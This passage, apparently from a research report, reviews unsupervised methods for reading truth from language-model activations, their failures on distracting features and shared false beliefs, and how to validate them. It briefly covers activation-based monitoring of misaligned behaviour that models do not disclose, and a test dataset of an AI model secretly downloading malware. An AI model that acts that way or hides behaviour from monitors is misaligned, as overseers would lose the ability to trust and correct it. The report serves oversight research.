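Across ten datasets and five models, contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after an adjustment that made half of them "Yes", and logistic regression trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The method closed about 24% of the gap between the models' own answers and logistic regression, or 63% of the gap between guessing and logistic regression. It was also less sensitive to prompt wording than the models' own answers were.

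In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result may not support premise 3, because the models behaved much the same when the added questions had correct answers. The unusual prompt, rather than imitation of mistakes, may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy.

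The consistency loss mattered less than the contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues took the difference between the two activations in each pair and found the direction along which these differences vary most, called the first principal component. This method ignores consistency, yet its average accuracy was 70.1%. Contrast-consistent search also sometimes did well even when fitted to a single pair. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is often a salient feature, meaning that it accounts for much of the variation in the activations. If so, these methods work because truth is the main thing that differs within a contrast pair, and they could fail wherever something else differs more.

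### Any yes-or-no feature can reach the lowest loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot single out truth. For any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, and its answer to each question is h.

Suppose h is 1 if the question ends in the word "Banana" and 0 if it ends in "Shed". For a "Banana" question, p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, so the loss is

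(1 − (1 − 0))² + min(1, 0)² = 0

For a "Shed" question, p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1, and the loss is again zero. The probe outputs "Yes" for every "Banana" question and "No" for every "Shed" question, regardless of the correct answer. A perfect truth probe also has a loss of zero, so a researcher can't use the loss to choose between them.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any pattern of answers, there is another probe with the same loss that gives those answers. The new probe replaces p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on the questions where the answer has to change. The theorem holds for a corrected version of the loss, which removes the original's slight bias toward low probabilities. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), a later reworking of the method, likewise notes that one would expect this kind of consistency from every binary variable.

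The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that fitting will find them. A linear probe needs a direction along which "Banana" raises the score of one text in a pair and lowers the score of the other, while "Shed" does the reverse. A direction that only detects "Banana" would shift both texts by the same amount, so p⁺ and p⁻ would rise together and the consistency loss would be high. It isn't obvious that a language model would represent the odd combination the probe needs, so experiments had to settle this.

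### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues took prompts about whether a film review is positive or negative and added "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. They then ran three unsupervised methods on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters: contrast-consistent search, the first principal component, and k-means, which sorts activations into two clusters. All three predicted the sentiment well without the added words, but their accuracy fell to 50% with them. The first principal component and k-means predicted the added word instead. The results of contrast-consistent search depended on the probe's random starting weights, and in many of the 50 runs the probe predicted the word with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression trained on correct labels still predicted the sentiment, so the activations still contained that information.

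Real datasets are unlikely to end their questions in "Banana" or "Shed", so Farquhar and colleagues also tested the effect of stating an opinion in the prompt. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then says she thinks the review is positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Her opinion had less effect on models finetuned to follow instructions, where the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

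This resembles a probe that follows the supervisor's belief, but Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation. Each text in the pair ends with "positive" or "negative", as does the sentence about Alice, so the probe may only be detecting whether the two words match.

Their next experiment avoids this by never stating Alice's opinion on the question at hand. The task is to name the topic of a text. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answers correctly unless the text is about a company, when she answers wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test questions were about companies. The probes from contrast-consistent search differed only in their starting weights, and almost half of them gave the wrong answers that Alice would give on the company questions, while still doing well on the other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right answers, although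 the activations now formed clusters by Alice's opinion as well as by topic.

This experiment is the most relevant to the firm. It shows that a supervisor's implied belief can become prominent enough for an unsupervised probe to find, though the belief did not dominate the results of every method. The examples in the prompt also spelled out Alice's bias, whereas the firm's system would need to have learned in training that engineers overlook shared power supplies.

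On TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the instructions, without adding a distracting feature. With Chinchilla, all three methods did better when the prompt asked for literal answers free of common myths. A firm without labels for its hard questions would not know which of several reasonable prompts to use.

Stricter consistency checks might help, such as requiring the answer to "A and B" to fit the answers to A and to B. A feature that tracks a random word would fail many such checks. Farquhar and colleagues expect a feature that tracks a person's beliefs to pass them, because those beliefs are also largely consistent. Burns had earlier suggested that a model would contain only a few features this much like truth, so people could list them and choose the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many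 political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. The firm needs to distinguish the truth from a single false belief, that two backups never fail together. This belief does not contradict anything else the engineers believe, so a feature that tracks their beliefs could pass every logical check they know how to write.

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses a richer kind of consistency. Its method, internal coherence maximization, uses a language model's predictions to label a whole set of questions. The method doesn't fit a probe, but the firm could then use those labels to fit one.

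The method searches for the set of labels with the highest score, where

score = α × (sum of log P(label | question, all the other labelled questions)) − number of contradictions

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each question, the method puts the other labelled questions in the prompt as examples and records the probability the model gives to that question's label. A label raises the score if the model can predict it from the others. The contradictions are simple, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. The constant α sets the balance between mutual predictability and contradictions.

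There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few questions, usually eight.
2. It picks another question, preferably one related to those it has already labelled.
3. It gives that question the label the model finds most likely in light of the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it compares the consistent ways of relabelling the two and keeps the one with the highest score.
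5. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, it accepts with probability e^(Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.
6. It returns to step 2, and may pick a question it has already labelled.

Step 5 lets the search recover from a bad start. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted when T is 10 and a 0.7% chance when T has fallen to 1. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

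Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of statements about which action is more harmless. One pair is "honesty is more harmless than lying" and its reverse, and the other compares writing correct code with cheating on tests. For the labels to be consistent, the two statements in each pair must get opposite labels, which leaves four possible sets. The set that marks honesty and correct code as more harmless scores highest because it fits the model's existing concept of harmlessness. The model's understanding of the word also determines which group of statements is the true one, which contrast-consistent search does not determine.

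They tested the method on pretrained Llama 3 models, which had been trained only to predict text. The table shows the accuracy of models finetuned on different labels and of the best linear probe from contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Labels from the method | Labels from people or answer keys | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
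| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The human labels in the last row came from crowdworkers, with one judgement per example. The method also matched correct labels at guessing an author's gender, which people do poorly. Wen and colleagues then used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with professional human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

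Simpler methods come close to these results. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that a prompt with randomly labelled examples recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. This suggests that the examples helped mostly by showing what the task was. Consistent bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions as examples for the next round and removes contradictions each time, recovered 83% to 100% of the gap.

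The TruthfulQA figure is also too high. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the consistency rule for this dataset used the correct labels, because it required answers to the same question to get the same label whenever their correct labels matched. For example, four wrong answers to a question about European cities had to be labelled all true or all false. If the model labelled one of them false, the rule corrected the other three.

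Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the method. With the original code and settings, the accuracy of its labels for chatbot replies rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. A firm without correct labels would not have known when to stop. Increasing the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples improved models finetuned on correct labels by about another 10 points, but the simple unsupervised methods gained much less or nothing. These methods seem to elicit what a model has already learned without teaching it much.

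### A preference the model could not guess

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which their method, internal coherence maximization, had to fail. They paired poems so that exactly one in each pair mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method's labels led to accuracy no better than guessing. A mention of the sun is easy to detect, but it is unrelated to the model's concept of poetic quality.

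The sun example is extreme because the correct answers depend on an arbitrary taste, whereas models plainly have a concept of truth. But it still shows that selecting for consistency can only pick out a concept the model already associates with the prompt, and that this may not be the concept the user has in mind.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a mathematical account of this dependence. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

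log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + log P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where each term is the log-probability of an answer given the answers before it. Internal coherence maximization uses a close variant in which each label depends on all the others. They prove that maximizing coherence is equivalent to preferring the answers that take the fewest bits to describe, when a pretrained model determines how many bits an answer takes. Among all preferences of this kind, the one with the best guarantee for the worst case uses the model whose probabilities are closest to the process that generates the correct answers. In practice, they argue, this is a pretrained language model.

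The method therefore relies on pretraining in place of the missing labels, so its accuracy depends on the text the model learned from. If almost every text about power grids wrongly assumes that backups fail independently, answers that repeat this mistake will be easier for the model to predict than correct ones, and coherence would favour the mistake. The guarantee also requires some labelled questions of the same kind as the ones to be answered, and the firm has none from the argument.

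### Datasets where truth does not stand out

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets are too favourable because truth is their most salient feature, about half the examples are correct, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and used them to compare unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard ones.

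Canavan and colleagues gave their methods labelled easy questions and unlabelled hard ones, like those the firm had. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, which had to judge each statement without writing out any reasoning. They trained the easy-to-hard probe only on Marks and Tegmark's dataset of comparisons between numbers. The other methods included contrast-consistent search, the first principal component and bootstrapped prompting, which uses the model's own predictions as examples. The researchers chose the layer that was best for contrast-consistent search on the ordinary mathematics dataset, and used test labels to decide which end of an unsupervised direction represented true statements. Both choices favour the unsupervised probes.

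To test salience, they gave the model two solutions to a mathematics problem, one right and one wrong, and asked which was more correct. They then added a distracting feature to one of the two at random:

| Added feature | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor gives the same answer as one solution | Over 10 points |
| One solution has extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

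The small losses show that truth was more salient than some incidental features. Another person's opinion caused the largest loss, and it is also the competing feature that most concerns the firm.

More natural features caused larger failures. The LIAR dataset contains political statements with a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods correctly followed political leaning. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, all except ensembles of principal components still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many political claims are accurate, in which case part of the failure would come from premise 1 not holding. But a lack of knowledge would not explain why the scores followed political leaning instead of being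 close to random.

A dataset of comments from news sites gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely.

The easy-to-hard probe could fail in the same ways, even though it was trained on correct labels. Its training data were comparisons between numbers, which don't vary in political leaning, so training didn't penalize the probe for using that feature. The firm's textbook statements would have the same gap for any feature that varies in the argument but not in the textbooks.

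### When nearly every example is correct

Most claims in the firm's argument may well be true, with one or two serious errors among hundreds. This makes it harder for unsupervised probes to find the truth. Suppose truth shifts the activation of a "Yes" text by a if the claim is correct and by −a if it isn't. If a share r of the claims is correct, the average shift is (2r − 1)a. Subtracting it leaves the following:

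| Share of correct claims | Correct claim | Incorrect claim | Variance due to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | a | −a | a² |
| 99% | 0.02a | −1.98a | 0.04a² |
| 100% | 0 | (none) | 0 |

When 99% of the claims are correct, an incorrect claim still stands out along the truth direction, but the direction is much harder to find. Another feature that divides the claims evenly needs only a fifth of truth's strength to account for as much of the variation.

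The experiments only partly agree with this calculation. On the mathematics problems, contrast-consistent search and the first principal component did much worse when every solution in the unlabelled training data was correct. But when every solution was incorrect, they did about as well as on balanced data or better. Both cases should be equally bad according to the calculation. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising, and the result may depend on how convincing the model found the wrong solutions.

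They then used a more realistic task, detecting malicious computer commands. Each example was a sequence of ten commands, written by an AI model that was either doing its assigned job or secretly downloading and running malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, while no other method exceeded 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe was trained only on comparisons between numbers, so the lack of malicious examples could not affect it.

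On the 8-billion-parameter model, the same probe reached only 0.67, while contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 on balanced data. With fewer than 700 test sequences, the sampling error on these figures is about ±0.04. The easy-to-hard probe's improvement on the larger model is therefore much clearer than its disadvantage on the smaller one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results fit the earlier hint in Bao and colleagues' work that truth directions transfer better in more capable models.

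The unsupervised methods did poorly on the commands even with balanced data. In a blog post about the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues attribute this to salient features such as text length.

The firm could balance its data by adding the negation of every claim, so that exactly half of the statements are true. But if 99% of the original claims are true, 99% of their negations are false, and a probe could classify almost every statement correctly by detecting the word "not". It would be wrong about the claims that matter, which are the false originals and their true negations.

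### Confident scores for questions with no settled answer

A probe should give intermediate scores to questions the model cannot answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this on a mix of mathematics solutions and political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. The opinions have no objectively correct label, so a good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and the opinions in between.

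They measured relative confidence, the share of the variation in scores that comes from within the mathematics questions:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

Here G stands for the scores of the mathematics solutions, P for those of the political opinions, and μ for the average of each group. Three invented cases show how it behaves:

| Var(G) | Var(P) | Difference in averages | Relative confidence | Interpretation |
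|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.94 | The opinions get intermediate scores |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | The opinions get scores as extreme as the mathematics |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.10 | The probe mainly separates the two subjects |

Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 0.60. If the two groups had the same average score, a value of 0.60 would mean the mathematics scores were only about 1.2 times as spread out as the political ones.

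Contrast-consistent search failed by learning to tell mathematics from politics, partly because the data mixed two such different sources. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the mathematics well but ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. This second failure is more worrying because the scores would look like ordinary answers to ordinary questions.

If premise 1 fails and the firm's system has no answer about the power grid, the score should be close to the middle, but these experiments give little reason to expect that it will be. A confident score is therefore not evidence that the system has the answer.

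### Combining methods and averaging many probes

Canavan and colleagues hoped to improve their results in two ways. One was to combine unlabelled hard questions, which show which features are prominent on such questions, with labelled easy ones, which could help to exclude the wrong features. They fitted a single probe to minimize a weighted sum of the contrast-consistent loss on the hard questions and the ordinary loss on the easy ones.

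The other hope was that truth would be among the prominent features even if it was not the most prominent. They therefore built ensembles, which add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes. The probes were either random directions or the leading principal components. In one version, each probe got a weight of 1 or −1, depending on whether it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples. In the other, the weight grew with the probe's AUROC on the easy questions, in proportion to

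e^(AUROC / 0.1)

so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy questions would count about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

These methods helped, but not reliably. Ensembles of principal components avoided picking up political leaning on the LIAR dataset but still picked up toxicity on the news comments. On the malicious commands with unbalanced data, no combination scored above 0.75, so on the larger model they all did worse than the easy-to-hard probe alone. Normalizing each cluster of activations separately, which is meant to reduce the effect of distracting features, made no appreciable difference when a professor endorsed one of the solutions.

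Labels on easy questions can rule out a candidate direction only if its output differs from the truth on those questions. They would rule out a direction that detects "Banana" or political leaning, provided these features vary in the easy data. But even with better algorithms, they would not distinguish the truth from the engineers' beliefs, because the two match on the easy questions.

### Whether truth will be the most salient feature

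Defenders of unsupervised methods can point out that truth, or the correct answer to the question, was the most salient feature on many datasets, even though nobody chose those datasets for that reason. Burns and colleagues found this on tasks as different as judging film reviews and completing stories. Canavan and colleagues had to look for features strong enough to compete with truth, and changes of tense had almost no effect. Unsupervised methods also use no human labels, so errors in those labels cannot affect them.

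Critics reply that nothing guarantees the same result on the datasets that matter, and the evidence supports them. Researchers compile test sets so that each question has one clear answer and little else varies with that answer. The claims in the firm's argument come from one system trying to support one conclusion. They may differ more in how technical they are, or in how confidently the system states them, than in whether they are true. A supervisor's mistakes can also affect the probe without any labels, through the texts from which the model learned what people believe.

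Canavan and colleagues warn that the failures would also be hard to detect. Unsupervised methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels, so a firm that uses one there cannot measure its accuracy and may not learn that it doesn't work until after serious harm. Good results on school mathematics would not have revealed the confusion of accuracy with political leaning.

The firm can still test whether the probe is tracking particular features instead of truth, because it can label many of those features even on the hard claims. It can record the length of each claim, how confidently the system states it and which part of the grid it concerns. It can also ask the engineers to guess whether each claim is true. If the probe's scores match one of these features almost perfectly, the probe is probably tracking that feature rather than truth. Agreement with the engineers is the hardest case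 to interpret, because they may be right about most of the claims. The engineers could spend their limited checking time on the claims where they and the probe disagree, since those are the informative ones.

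## What tests with known answers show about questions without them

Premise 5 is that a probe's performance on questions with known answers is a good guide to its performance on questions without them. Every experiment described so far relies on this premise, because the researchers had the answers and only withheld them while fitting the probe. The engineering firm has no such answers about its power grid, so it has to decide how far to trust results from questions that somebody could already answer.

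### Sandwiching

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned this practice into a general experimental design called sandwiching, following a 2021 proposal by Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. When the non-experts are convinced they have succeeded, the experts grade the results. The researchers then improve the method and repeat the experiment until non-experts can succeed on the first attempt without expert feedback, as everyone will have to once a system knows more than the best available experts.

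Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. Ten people answered multiple-choice questions, either from academic and professional exams or about a story of roughly 5,000 words that they had five minutes to read. They could ask the assistant anything but could not retrain it or look inside it. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of experts.

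| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but their confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, even more than their accuracy did. When the group's combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest on the scale, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the reading questions, rather than the expected 1%.

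The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which of their strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removes one of the main difficulties of real oversight, which is recognising without an answer key that a method is reliable enough to use.

Answer keys can also help a probe less obviously, as when a researcher tries every layer and uses the answers to pick the best one to report. When Wen and colleagues compared their own method, internal coherence maximization, with contrast-consistent search, they reported the latter's accuracy at the layer and direction where it was highest. This favored contrast-consistent search, but the firm could not make the same choice without an answer key. They adjusted the constant α in their own method by watching how fast the search ran, which requires no labels.

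Picking the layer with the highest score inflates the reported score even if all the layers are equally good. Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.60 at each of 32 layers, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured score will then be about 0.64. Errors at neighbouring layers are usually correlated, so the real inflation is smaller.

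### Where the tests differ from the firm's case

| Most tests | The firm's case | How the tests make probes look |
|---|---|---|
| Short yes-or-no statements, half of them true | A long argument with a few errors | Mostly too good |
| Small open models | A frontier system | Too bad at finding knowledge, perhaps too good at ignoring supervisors' beliefs |
| Supervisor errors that follow one simple rule | Many overlapping errors | Too good where the errors are shared beliefs |
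| Concepts and answers that people already have | Reasoning that may use unfamiliar concepts | Too good |

A short statement contains everything the model needs to judge it, and the model can gather that information at the last token. The conclusion of the firm's argument depends on hundreds of claims, and it is unclear whether any single activation reflects them all.

Balanced test sets also obscure how many false alarms a probe will raise when most claims are true. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of true claims, but the number of false alarms does. Suppose 3 of 300 claims are false, and the firm sets a threshold that flags 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones. It will flag two or three false claims along with about 59 true ones.

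Tests on short statements may underestimate probes in one respect. Many of them require the model to judge a statement without first writing out any reasoning. The firm's system has already written three hundred pages, so its activations may contain conclusions that a question alone would not produce.

A probe could probably find more in a frontier system than tests on small models suggest. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. If more of the work happens in the activations, a probe has more to read, though not necessarily along a single direction. But a more capable model may also represent its supervisors' beliefs more clearly.

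The simple rules in the tests make errors unusually regular. Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, whereas one engineer might misread a diagram and another might rely on an outdated manual. Such scattered mistakes partly average out across many labels, so a test with one consistent rule can be harder than a real case. But the tests with Bob don't include mistakes that a whole profession shares, which the system may have learned in pretraining.

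Finally, the tests ask about capitals, sums and exam subjects, for which people already know the concepts and the answers. Bowman and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so a model has had some training on the format too. The firm's question also uses a familiar concept, a chain of failures, but the system's answer might depend on a pattern in the grid that no engineer has a name for. A probe fitted on textbook facts would then work only if the system had already translated its finding into the engineers' terms.

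More validation on checkable questions does not remove these differences. Two probes can pass the same validation and still contradict each other on other questions, as happened with the allies and rivals. On unlabelled questions, such a failure could go unnoticed.

### Guessing an author's gender

Most answer keys come from people who worked out or judged the answers. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues asked a model which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. People do this task badly, but the bloggers had reported their own gender, so the researchers could score the model without relying on readers' guesses.

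Five annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs, where guessing gives 50%. They were right on only 53.8% of the 48 pairs they labelled as training examples. A Llama model that learned from the labels of internal coherence maximization was right on 79.7% of test pairs, compared with 80.5% when it learned from the blog authors' own reports and 77.0% when it learned from GPT-4o's labels.

These figures limit how closely the model can have followed human opinion. A model that simply reproduced readers' guesses would have scored about 60%. If people are wrong on 40% of pairs and the model is right on about 80% of all pairs, the model must be right on at least half of the pairs that people get wrong. "Half" is only a rough estimate, because the human figure has a sampling error of about ±10 points.

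This is the best evidence so far that a method without labels can go well beyond what people can judge. But it is indirect evidence about truth probes, because the model learned from its own predictions and the researchers did not fit a probe to its activations for this task. Researchers could next fit a probe on readers' labels for the pairs they find easy, then score it against the self-reports.

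The gender task is also easier than the firm's problem in two ways. First, models have probably read a lot of text whose author's gender is clear from a name or from the text itself, so they could learn directly how gender relates to writing style. No comparable collection of solved cases exists for the firm's grid. Second, the readers' guesses were weak and showed no sign of a confident, shared mistake. A probe would be much more likely to track a belief that backups never fail together, instead of the truth, than to track guesses like these.

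### Judging research proposals

Some questions can be graded only by expert judgement, and experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this disagreement on AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. For each prompt, four of the researchers scored the proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

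Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found similarly low agreement in peer review. In reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time.

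To get a usable answer key, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence preferences with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The filtering makes the key more reliable, but it also discards the comparisons experts found hardest to settle, which are the most like uncheckable questions.

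The best model in the August 2026 tests, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences on 60% of the pairs, give or take about 10 points. Most other models' results were indistinguishable from chance. One reason was that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models improved by 17 points on 18 pairs where both proposals had the same prompt.

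*TASTE* tests the judgements that models state, not their activations, so a model's low score does not mean that a probe would fail. A probe's high score would also be hard to interpret, because the answer key consists of experts' preferences, and a probe could match it by tracking either the quality of a proposal or what experts like. A model would also lose points for being right where the experts were wrong.

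The recorded discussions also show what real supervisors' disagreements are like:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work | 23% |
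| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings resemble random errors, which a probe can average out given enough labels. Different expectations and gaps in knowledge, which together account for 32% of cases, are closer to the consistent beliefs that a probe may copy. In a further 21% of cases, the researchers disagreed about values, and there may be no fact for a truth probe to find.

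An answer key based on results avoids some of these problems. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models by how much computing power their experiments needed to match the best human expert's result on eight AI research tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't contradict the results from *TASTE*, since designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals. But it does show the advantage of a key that experts don't write, because a model can then score higher than they do.

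### Questions whose answers arrive later

A stronger test of premise 5 would use questions that nobody can answer when the probe scores them. No published study of truth probes appears to have done this, so what follows is only a design:

1. The firm freezes the system, the probe's weights, the layer and the threshold.
2. For each open question, it records the probe's score, the system's stated answer and the engineers' best guess, and it stores the activations.
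3. When the answer arrives, it scores all three against it.
4. Once enough answers have arrived, it fits a new probe to some of the stored activations and tests it on the rest, which gives a ceiling for the original probe.

The most informative questions are those on which the probe and the engineers disagree, because on a yes-or-no question exactly one of them is right. If the probe is right in 65% of the disagreements, the firm needs about 85 disagreements for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. If the probe and the engineers disagree on one question in five, the firm needs about 425 questions with known answers.

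*IdeaTaste* (2026) already separates past from future in a similar way, though without probes. It gave six models a collection of research papers ending in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with papers the same research communities published in 2026. Its scores measure how closely the proposals resemble what researchers later did, not whether the proposals are true.

Forecasts are a plentiful source of open questions. The firm could ask whether a certain substation will fail within a year, for example. But part of the answer may depend on weather that no model can know about, so even a perfect probe would make mistakes. Suppose half of the events have a 70% chance of happening and the other half a 30% chance. A probe that detects this difference perfectly has an AUROC of only

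0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.70

A firm that compared this with a perfect score of 1 would wrongly conclude that its probe was poor.

Mathematical statements don't have this problem, because their truth does not depend on future events. Computer-checked proofs settled many unresolved statements in 2026. A program verifies every step of such a proof, so the answer doesn't depend on what experts find convincing. Researchers could use these statements now. They would take an open model whose training ended before the proof appeared, fit a probe on textbook theorems and false variants of them, and apply it to the newly settled statement as it was worded before the proof. They should fix all their choices in advance, since they already know the answers.

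Conjectures that turned out to be false would be especially useful tests. Mathematicians usually expect a prominent conjecture to be true, so a probe that tracked expert opinion would tend to score these conjectures as true. Baig and colleagues cite one example, a central conjecture in discrete geometry that an OpenAI model disproved in 2026.

A model that has just read an open conjecture may have no idea whether it is true. Premise 1 then fails, and the test reveals little about the probe. Researchers could instead wait until a system has written a long proof in ordinary mathematical prose, then record the probe's score for each intermediate claim before anyone translates the proof for the checking program. This would closely resemble the firm's situation, because the argument is too long for people to check and the system itself supports the conclusion. If the program rejects the proof,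 the claims in it may still be true, so researchers should count only those that someone later proves or disproves.

Even this design would leave some doubt, because the questions that get answers may be easier than the rest. Suppose the firm records 1,000 verdicts, 300 of the questions get answers within two years, and the probe is right on 80% of those. Its accuracy on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 24%, if it is wrong on all of the other 700, to 94%, if it is right on all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the 80% figure applies to the whole set only if the answered questions resemble the unanswered ones. The firm could partly check this assumption by testing whether the probe is less accurate on the questions that took longest to settle.

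### How Anthropic uses activations now

Anthropic already uses activations to monitor its models, but for a different purpose. Lindsey says the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to research that could help safety work within about 18 months. The team worries that monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning will miss more as models do more reasoning they don't write down. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

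These tools help the team notice misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention and investigate its cause. Scoring factual claims that nobody can check is a different task. Investigators can often compare a warning about misbehaviour with a log of what the model did, but the firm may have nothing to compare the score for a claim about its grid with until something fails.
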